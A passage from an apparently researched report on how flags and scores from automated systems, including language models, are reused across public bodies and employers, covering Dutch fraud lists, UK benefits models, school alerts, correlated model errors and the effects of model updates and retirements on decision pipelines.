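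PwC found no sign that the benefits office had passed scores to outside bodies, and the office had refused such requests. Staff had also supplied scores on request within the office without keeping a log, so the full extent of the reuse is unknown.

### A fraud list that kept cleared people on it

The Dutch tax authority also kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or "fraud signalling facility", which was a database rather than a model. The most detailed account is the 2021 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*. Between November 2013 and February 2020, the list grew to 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people, plus about 30,000 business owners. Some entries came from rules that picked out unusual tax returns. Others were anonymous tips, police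 reports or other authorities' requests for information about someone. About 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud.

Many entries were wrong from the start. Staff uploaded the results of the selection rules in bulk, with the box for "fraud" ticked by default. The team had assumed that nobody would do anything with the tick. An employee explained that about 80% of the people whose returns the team examined had filed incorrectly, but acknowledged that this did not make them fraudsters.

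Later users had little chance of spotting such errors. About 100,000 entries from older systems had no traceable source, and many newer ones had only "other" as their source. Two of the three main departments using FSV generally did not record their investigation results in it, so a person could be cleared in another system but remain a suspect in FSV. The tax authority had never deleted old entries, and the oldest dated from 2000. Some front-desk staff could see only whether a person was on the list.

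When an employee added an entry, FSV displayed how many times the person was already listed. An internal assessment explained that one report meant little, but two could justify an investigation. This reasoning is sound if the reports are independent. In the grant office's group A, one flag meant a 49% chance of a misstatement. A second, independent flag with the same error rates would raise the chance to 94%, but if someone added the second flag only because they saw the first, it would stay at 49%. An employee who saw that a person was listed twice could not tell whether the entries were independent without tracing both to their source, which was often impossible.

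### From "possible fraud" to a refused payment plan

The clearest change of meaning involved a tick box called "1x1", which the benefits office used for possible fraud but the debt-collection department read as proven fraud. People with the tick who asked for a personal payment plan or help restructuring their debts were therefore refused. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021) gives PwC's estimate that this may have happened to about 1,000 of the 9,084 people the benefits office had listed. The estimate is based on 450 files, and some of the refusals may have had other reasons.

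Someone denied debt restructuring because of a tick would keep the debt, which could raise their risk score and lead to another check. The risk-classification model used unpaid benefit debts as a feature, and the people it selected for rent benefit checks owed €4,450 on average, compared with €947 for all recipients. No inquiry traced a person through this whole loop, but the tax authority had every part of it in place.

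Three models that assessed businesses' VAT returns also counted being on the FSV list as a risk indicator. Ministers told Parliament that FSV supplied some of the benefits model's initial data in 2013. But the model started in April that year and FSV in November, so the data may have come from the older list that FSV replaced.

PwC estimated that the benefits office had put 48% of the 9,084 people on a list, so each new application or change went to an official. For 6%, it had stopped a benefit without establishing that anything was wrong. About 12% experienced no material effect. PwC attributed many of the effects to the office's unpredictable handling of cases rather than to FSV itself. That is fair, but the two are hard to separate. Officials followed dozens of different routes through about ten systems, and 44% of the files lacked a report explaining the irregularity they had found, so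 a tick in FSV may have been the most definite information an official had.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that PwC searched about 300,000 e-mails and found 536 that shared the tax authority's FSV information with third parties. Four contained lists totalling more than 11,000 citizen numbers and went to a software developer, a consultancy and an employee's private address. Most of the others concerned individuals. The recipients included municipalities, benefits agencies and the criminal justice system, and in 25 cases private organisations such as health insurers and consultancies. The inquiry did not cover why the tax authority had shared the information, and it left about 80 other shared mailboxes unexamined.

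In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022), found that FSV had no legal basis, lacked a clear purpose, contained inaccurate data and kept it too long. The minister accepted the findings. Officials had earlier stressed that FSV had no automated links to other systems and no effect unless a person acted on it, but according to the regulator, some payment plans were refused automatically. Both accounts can be true if an official looked up the tick and then applied a fixed rule.

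### What "directly" means in the UK

DWP, the UK's benefits department, has used a machine-learning model to assess requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and advances are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In 2026 it has also been testing another model on live claims to help choose which ones staff should review.

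In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. In its answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures.

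The answer is consistent with using a model to choose claims for review, because staff can still decide which claims to refer to investigators. But the model affects who is investigated. If it selects 100 claims and staff refer ten, staff have made all ten decisions, but they could not have referred any other claim through that route. Figures on the reviews would therefore have been more useful than a statement about direct referrals.

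DWP's own analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the Advances model selected and in the outcomes, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. These differences might reflect bias, real differences in fraud, or both. Records from selected claims alone can't show which, for the same reason that the grant office's records couldn't.

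DWP defends its approach in *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), arguing that it can't ignore fraud and that asking everyone for full evidence before paying an advance would add steps for all legitimate claimants. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from DWP. It closed the matter without further action in August 2026, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

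Existing claimants can also face a Targeted Case Review, in which DWP checks whether a Universal Credit award is correct. Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP uses automation to select people for these reviews and demands documents with minimal explanation. Millions of people will go through a review in the coming years. The first empirical study of claimants' experience of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), is based on interviews with 22 claimants.

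The UK evidence is about who gets selected. It doesn't establish that another body received flags from the Advances model and misread them, as happened with the Dutch tick box. The risk of such misreading would grow if DWP kept a record that a model had selected someone and let other teams see it after a review had found nothing wrong.

### School records on a sheriff's list

Schools in Pasco County, Florida, tracked grades, attendance and discipline to find pupils who needed help. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office combined these data with child-welfare records and its own files to list 420 children who might become offenders. The office used a set of criteria rather than a trained model, and wrote in its manual that the aim was to find young people "destined to a life of crime". Parents and children did not know about the list.

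A poor grade can be a good reason to offer tutoring, but it is weak evidence of future crime. Records of abuse at home are an even starker example, because they were made to protect children and the police used them as a reason to watch those children.

The sheriff's office said it used the list to help deputies based in schools offer mentoring and support. The federal education department began investigating whether the district had broken student privacy law, and the district restricted deputies' access to its data.

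A separate programme in the same office scored people on their criminal records and sent deputies to the homes of those rated likely to reoffend. It targeted about 1,000 people over five years. Deputies returned repeatedly and sometimes issued fines for things such as long grass or missing house numbers. Each fine added another official record on a household that deputies were visiting because of a score. In a December 2024 legal settlement, the sheriff's office admitted that the programme had violated people's constitutional rights. The admission did not cover the list of schoolchildren, and it isn't known how many children, if any, moved from one list to the other.

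### Calculated grades and university places

When the pandemic led England to cancel its 2020 exams, the exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to calculate A-level grades, which most English universities use for admission. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's past results and its students' previous attainment. It then assigned those grades in rank order. A strong student at a school with weak past results could miss a top grade because nobody there had recently achieved one. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which tended to be more generous. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

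The model lowered 39% of the grades teachers had predicted. Universities had made offers that depended on particular grades, and a calculated B looked the same as a B earned in an exam. The calculated grade did not show that the teacher had predicted an A, or that the calculation was less certain for some students.

Ofqual argued that it had to adjust the predictions to keep grades comparable between schools and years, and that its tests had found no systematic bias against particular groups. Its concern about grade inflation was justified. Four days after results day, following protests, the government switched to teachers' predictions, and the share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, compared with 25% in 2019. But although the adjustment kept average grades stable, it did not make individual grades accurate enough for deciding who could study medicine.

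The reversal also shows how hard it is to undo decisions based on a model's output. According to UCAS, the UK's university admissions service, about 15,000 students who had lost their first-choice place met its conditions once the grades were corrected. Some courses were already full because universities had given those places to others, and some students had to wait a year.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

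Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses machine learning to predict whether pupils in roughly the sixth to ninth grades will finish high school on time. It scores more than 200,000 pupils a year, and schools see a risk label for each. The system is a useful comparison because its scores stay in education and are used for their intended purpose.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied almost a decade of data from Wisconsin's dropout early warning system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They found that the scores ranked pupils' risk accurately. To see whether the high-risk label helped, they compared very similar pupils just above and just below the threshold for receiving it. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

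They also found that the state could direct help about as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, because dropout is concentrated in particular places. That approach would avoid giving individual pupils a label that someone else could later misuse.

The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that nearly three-quarters of the pupils predicted not to graduate on time did graduate on time, and that these false alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. Support may have helped some of these pupils graduate, but the study by Perdomo and colleagues makes it unlikely that support explains most of the false alarms. The state's education department defended the scores as a way to direct help to pupils whom an unequal school system was failing. A false alarm does little damage if it leads only to extra tutoring, but it could do much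 more if a teacher lowered their expectations of the pupil or if the label was used in a list like Pasco County's.

### When school software alerts the police

Many US schools use software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of violence or self-harm. In 2025 the Associated Press reported the case of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in an online chat about killing people. Software made by Gaggle detected it, and police arrested her that morning. They interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment rather than a matter for the police.

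The software correctly detected the words in the chat, but the context that made them a joke had much less influence on what happened next. Elsewhere, in Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them not to be a problem. In Polk County, Florida, about 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which authorities committed a pupil to hospital for a psychiatric examination. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, and supporters of the software argue that it saves lives.

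A case in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025 shows how a correction can get lost. An Omnilert camera system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district's security team reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal, who didn't know that, told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called for support. Armed police handcuffed the 16-year-old and found no weapon. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed, since its role was to send an image to people for a quick check. That check did catch the error, but the result didn't reach the principal in time, much as the results of Dutch investigations did not reach FSV.

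### How few cases involve language models

| Case | Kind of system |
|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Statistical model trained on past cases |
| FSV | Database of tips, reports and results from selection rules |
| DWP's Advances model | Machine-learning classifier |
| Pasco County's list of schoolchildren | Fixed criteria |
| England's 2020 grades | Statistical model |
| Wisconsin's dropout scores | Machine-learning model |
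| Gaggle alerts | Machine learning applied to text, with human review |
| Baltimore County gun alert | Image recognition |

These cases are evidence of how organisations handle flags, but none is a documented case of a language model's flag being reused for another purpose. Gaggle comes closest because it classifies text, though the reports of arrests don't establish that a language model produced the alerts. The cases also can't show how often language models will cause similar harm.

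Language models could still make reuse easier. Almost every FSV entry had a notes field with room for about two pages of text, and roughly 18,500 entries by the tax departments contained medical details. Nobody could have read half a million notes to find, say, everyone with a mental illness. A language model could do so cheaply and turn each note into a new label, even if the note was an unverified tip from a neighbour.

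Public bodies already use language models to produce flags, such as the vulnerability flags from DWP's letter scanner. If such a flag stayed on file, a fraud team could later read "financial hardship" as a motive for fraud. A summary of someone's care needs could be misused in the same way. To prevent this, the file would need to show when the model produced the flag, what it was for and whether anyone had confirmed it. The fraud team would also need to be able to see those details. Front-desk staff who used FSV could see only that a person was listed.

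## When many systems share one upstream model, and when it is updated

A tick in FSV affected people in several Dutch departments because staff there could look up the same list. Organisations that use the same language model can repeat each other's mistakes without sharing any records, because the model may misread a letter in the same way for each of them. A change by whoever maintains the model can also alter decisions in all of these organisations at once.

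### The chance of rejection everywhere

Suppose five organisations offer hardship grants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same eligible person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five follow the same faulty label, each organisation's error rate is still 10%, but they all reject the same people, so one eligible person in ten gets nothing.

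Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this overlap:

homogenisation = share of people whom every organisation fails ÷ product of the organisations' failure rates.

Independent errors would produce a value of 1. With the shared label, the value is 0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000. It would also be 10,000 if each organisation failed 1% of people and all five failed one person in a million, so the value means little without the share of people whom all five fail.

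The overlap also depends on what each organisation combines with the label. If a false flag triggers a review by itself, all five offices review the applicant. If it instead adds 15 points to a base score, as in the milder grant office described earlier, the chance that all five review the applicant is only 0.5%, assuming the offices' base scores are unrelated.

### From theory to real applicants

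Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the organisations that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that rank the same applicants. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the person it ranks highest among those still available. Suppose one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters independently rank that applicant first 60% of the time and far down the list otherwise. An algorithm available to both firms ranks that applicant first 80% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

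| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 42% if both use recruiters. This is because when the shared ranking misses that applicant, both firms do. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm would choose but that leaves both worse off. A much better algorithm can still help. If both firms used one with 90% accuracy, each would have a 45% chance.

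Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data or a base model causes systems to fail in the same cases. They trained models for related tasks either on the same people's records or on different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation, while accuracy hardly changed. Adapting one large general-purpose model to several tasks gave mixed results. In a test with photographs, the errors of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared one.

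Commercial systems also fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services that companies such as Google and Amazon sold between 2020 and 2022. On one collection of texts, three sentiment services had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%, about 22 times as many. On photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors coincided more than two models' did. However, the models' overlap was greatest for patients with dark skin, while the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

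The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. The company's models scored how applicants played online games and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 0.02% of these people would have got none. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the paper's own analysis also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than chance would predict.

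These were not language models, and the data don't show who deserved a job. Most applicants applied only once, so few could experience repeated rejection. The researchers calculated that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model if they had applied for every position.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that using different language models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On a test with four answer options, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

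Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

Post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions, can make models more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between two invented job candidates before and after post-training. The rate of rejection by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of this increase reflects better judgement, because the post-trained models were better at matching candidates' skills to the job. But they were also 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and the rate of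 rejection by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age.

Comparing models in pairs can't show how often a larger set fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 letters, and each pair is wrong together on 10. If their errors were independent, we would expect those pairwise figures and one letter that all three get wrong. But with the same pairwise figures, all three could be wrong together on 10 letters or on none.

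Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. The true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and stronger models have since appeared.

An office therefore can't treat a second model's agreement as proof that a flag is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

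How much of the overlap comes from the models themselves is disputed, because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, and much of the excess agreement in earlier data disappeared. For some pairs it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a weakness shared by all the models would look like a set of hard questions. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their correlation became visible only when the researchers added models from other companies. Which explanation is right matters to a developer choosing a second model, but as Toups and colleagues point out, the consequences for someone whom every system fails are the same either way.

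### The case for sharing a model

A shared model may be more accurate than anything its users could build alone. Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply to all five grant organisations.

| | Five separate models, 10% error each | One shared model, 10% error | One shared model, 4% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | 40,951 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
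| People wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

If one approval is enough, as with a loan, the separate models are much safer despite their higher error rate. If each decision matters separately, as when five agencies handle five different benefits, the better shared model does less harm in total but concentrates it on 4,000 people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that exclusion on a large scale is unfair to the people excluded, even if overall accuracy is high.

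When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people unemployed, because when one person is rejected, the job is still open to another. In a theoretical model, Peng and Garg (2023, *Monoculture in Matching Markets*) show that employers who share an algorithm tend to hire less suitable people, but that more applicants get their first choice, because those the algorithm ranks highly receive several offers and can choose among them.

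Sharing a model also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model. Firms did best with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. Firms can therefore lose more by using worse models than they gain from the added variety.

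### When others depend on an output

The owner of a model may not know who uses its output. At the grant office, the sentiment label goes into the case file. Suppose a housing team starts using "negative" to decide whom to call first. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers". The office's developers, unaware of the housing team's use, reword the prompt so that polite letters count as neutral. The label now describes tone more accurately, but polite tenants facing eviction move down the housing team's list. Sculley and colleagues warn that even improvements can do such damage, and suggest restricting access so that the owner knows who relies on a model.

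When a team adjusts another model's output to correct an error, a later fix to that model can introduce a new error. Suppose a supplier's score for financial need is 10 points too high for people who write long letters, and the grant office subtracts 10 points to compensate. If the supplier then fixes the fault without telling anyone, the office will keep subtracting the points, so these applicants will score 10 points too low and may lose their grants.

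Sculley and colleagues call a chain in which one model corrects another, and further models correct the correction, a "correction cascade". Improving any one of the models can make the whole system worse, so its developers may find it easier to leave a known fault in place. They can avoid the cascade by building the correction into the original model or training a separate one. Users can also keep a frozen copy of the upstream model until they have checked the new version, but this means running an older model for longer.

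### A better model with higher scores

An update can cause trouble even without hidden users or corrections. Suppose the grant office replaces its yes-or-no flag with a risk score from 0 to 1 and reviews every letter that scores at least 0.53. The old model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.10. The threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so about 10% of letters reach it.

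A new model is better at ranking letters by risk, but its average score is 0.43. The same threshold is now one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of letters reach it. The table gives hypothetical results for 10,000 letters, of which 500 contain a misstatement.

| | Old model, threshold 0.53 | New model, threshold 0.53 | New model, threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters flagged | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
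| Misstatements caught | 300 | 400 | 350 |
| False flags | 700 | 1,200 | 650 |

The new model is better in every respect with the threshold at 0.56, but with the old threshold, 500 more honest applicants face a review and staff have 600 more letters to check. A test of how well the model ranks letters would show only the improvement.

A rule that selects the 1,000 highest scores, similar to the Dutch benefits office's, would avoid this jump. But the number of reviews would also stay at 1,000 if misstatements really became more common.

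### Cases that used to work

Adjusting the threshold restores the number of flags, but a different set of people may receive them. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

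Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 letters and the new one on 930. The update might have fixed 30 letters and broken none, or fixed 80 and broken 50. In the second case the negative flip rate is 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6%, although accuracy rose by three percentage points in both cases.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured such changes in recent OpenAI models. They asked each of three versions 900 test questions, repeating each question 50 times because a model's answers can vary between tries. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

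| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
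| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so the share of questions that got worse would probably be smaller in routine work.

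In the last row, the fall of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04 when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. This matters especially for pipelines, because a program that expects an exact format could reject an answer over a stray symbol that a human reader might not notice.

Predicting which cases will break is difficult. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open-weight models and found that no single warning sign worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simple maths. For harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer more often added useful information. An office that still has access to the old model could use such signs to send doubtful cases back to it.

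Older evidence suggests that a small improvement in a model can still break many cases the old version handled correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these "negative flips" when the new model was only slightly better, and they affected summaries as well as answers to questions.

Updates may also do little for people whom several systems fail. When Amazon improved its sentiment service between 2020 and 2021, the service began to get 78 texts right that all three services in Toups and colleagues' study had got wrong. But it also began to get 78 texts wrong that the other two already got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change.

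### When the old version disappears

Keeping a frozen copy of a model works only while the provider still runs it, because every request fails once the model is shut down. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes in public software projects that had used hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown date. But in a hand-checked sample of these late switches, 40% were repairs to software in use, while others were planned changes or tidying up.

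Longer notice seems to help. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, about 13% of projects switched late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. The kind of service may explain part of the difference, because developers had to rewrite code to replace OpenAI's service and may therefore have planned earlier. The study also covers only projects with public code, which may be less carefully maintained than government systems.

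Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. In about 8% of the genuine switches that Kim's team checked by hand, the program had replaced the error with something that looked like a normal result. One app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the grant office's software recorded "no" whenever the model failed to answer, and the model failed on every letter, the scoring rule would treat all 10,000 as free of misstatements. Anyone tracking the number of flags would easily spot a fall to zero, but the problem would be much harder to notice if the model failed only on long letters.

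Few projects appear to have tested the replacement model thoroughly. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks whether cases that used to work still do.

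## Why evaluations of a single model miss these harms

Even a developer who runs a regression test on a replacement model may learn little about the decisions that depend on it. A component evaluation gives a model *m* test cases *t* with known answers *y* and averages its errors:

component error = average of error(*m*(*t*), *y*) over the test cases.

The harm a pipeline does is a different average:

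pipeline harm = average of cost(*d*(*m*(*t*), *x*), *y*) over the real cases.

Here *x* stands for the other features, and *d* for everything that happens between the model's output and the decision. For several reasons, a model with a low component error can still contribute to a lot of harm.

Evaluations of a single model miss these harms partly because a typical test set contains clean and complete cases, while a model in a pipeline receives whatever the previous stage passes on. In the maths experiments, Gemma 3 solved far fewer problems when later stages received the previous stage's output without the original problem.

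Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose model A makes 30 false flags and 20 misses on 1,000 letters, while model B makes 60 false flags and 5 misses. Model A is more accurate (95% against 93.5%), but an office looking for people at risk of self-harm would prefer B. A false flag does little harm if it only brings a faster reply, as with DWP's urgent messages.

The tester usually doesn't know what threshold or rule will later be applied to the model's output, yet the grant office's label errors changed 93 decisions under one rule and 496 under another. The test also omits the other inputs the later system uses, and adding a text score to a loan-default model changed how that model used its other inputs. Dwork and Ilvento proved that rules that are each fair on their own can be unfair in combination. People may also misread the output, as the Dutch debt collectors did when they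 treated a tick marking possible fraud as proof of fraud.

Testing can reduce some of these gaps if the supplier publishes sensitivity and false-positive rates at many thresholds. A buyer whose cases resemble the test cases can then weigh missed cases against false positives for itself. But these rates contain no information about the buyer's staff or the other features its system uses.

### What researchers measure

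In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed how computing researchers measure whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They screened 1,618 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and extracted 791 measures from 257 of them. They recorded which part of a system each measure assesses, counting some measures under more than one part.

| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
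|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| People's interaction with the output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

Few measures covered interactions between parts, though the review gives no exact number. Most measures that assessed a full system concerned energy use or carbon emissions. A pipeline's energy use is easy to calculate because it is the sum of what its stages use, but unfairness can't be added up as simply.

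The imbalance is greater for the harms most relevant to welfare and credit. Of the 198 measures that concerned lost money or opportunities, 83.8% assessed the model and only 7.1% assessed how people interact with its output.

Rismani and colleagues found no paper that linked a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Such links may well exist, but a developer who improves a component's score has little evidence of how much harm that prevents.

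Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion for judging the result. One familiar criterion is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Suppose each of two stages passes 80% of group A and 68% of group B. Both stages meet the criterion, with a ratio of 85%. If their results are independent, 64% of group A and 46% of group B pass both stages. That ratio is 72%, so the pipeline as a whole fails the criterion.

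The review covers papers only up to February 2024, so it misses most research on language-model pipelines. It also counts measures that researchers have published, which may differ from those banks and public bodies use internally.

### Who can see a stage, and who controls it

Neumann and Singh divide current audits of language models into two main kinds. Model audits test general abilities or change only one component, such as a safety filter. Application audits test the finished product but usually treat the model inside as a black box. They may reveal a failure without showing which combination of components caused it.

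Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way components affect one another along a chain. A component cascade is technical. For example, a database adds information, a prompt changes the model's behaviour, and a filter removes part of the answer. These effects can reinforce or cancel each other. A stakeholder cascade concerns the organisations and people who manage those components, and what each of them can see and control.

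At the grant office, the division might look like this.

| Party | Controls | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its updates | The office's rule and decisions |
| Software supplier | The prompt and the output format | The model's training, the caseworkers' habits |
| Grant office | The rule, the threshold and staff guidance | The model's training, changes to the prompt |
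| Applicant | The letter | Most of what happens to it |

The party that notices a problem may therefore be unable to fix it. A caseworker might see that many flagged letters come from second-language writers but have no way to change the model, while the developer, who could change it, never sees the pattern. SCHUFA's customers were in a similar position when they refused loans based on a score they generally couldn't explain.

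Publishing the model's weights only partly solves this, because an auditor could examine the model but not the prompts, filters and stored preferences that other companies add around it.

Chains can also change from case to case. In one of Neumann and Singh's examples, a moderation service's verdict determines which components process a post next. A branch that runs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of never running in a test of 100 random cases. AI agents that choose their own tools are even harder to test, since they may assemble a different chain for each task.

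The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often audits miss cascades. Its argument is stronger about explaining harms than about detecting them, because an application audit with realistic cases can measure an unfair result even if nobody yet knows its cause.

### Harm from systems that work as intended

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six mechanisms of harm in reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. One is "integration harm", in which a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but deploying it in a particular setting has harmful side effects.

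Hoffmann gives three main examples. Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to predicted customer numbers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system for detecting gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to respond to 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest.

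The Chicago case is the closest to a pipeline harm, because the system's alerts sent officers to one place when they might have been needed in another. A test of the detector could have measured whether any of the alerts were false, but not the delay for a caller across town, which depended on how many officers were free. The grant office would have a similar problem if 600 extra reviews held up everyone else's applications.

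Integration harm is a broader idea than pipeline harm. The Starbucks software could have caused the same hardship with no other model involved. In both kinds of harm, a program can do well on a test of its stated task while people end up worse off.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that safety depends on how people use a model. Hoffmann, who cites the essay, gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal information. A request to write an email often doesn't make the sender's intent clear. A safeguard strict enough to block phishing emails would probably block some honest ones too.

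Raman, Shen and colleagues apply the same argument to fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They describe a model altered so that it never produces racist language. The model could then be useless for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home, even though the change may seem an obvious improvement.

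The argument is consistent with some models being safer than others. Rickman's test on care records, for example, gave councils a good reason to prefer Llama 3's summaries to Gemma's. The argument matters most when the ranking of models changes with the use, as with models A and B above. In such cases, buyers can't all rely on the same safety score to choose a model.

### The "preparatory task" exemption in EU law

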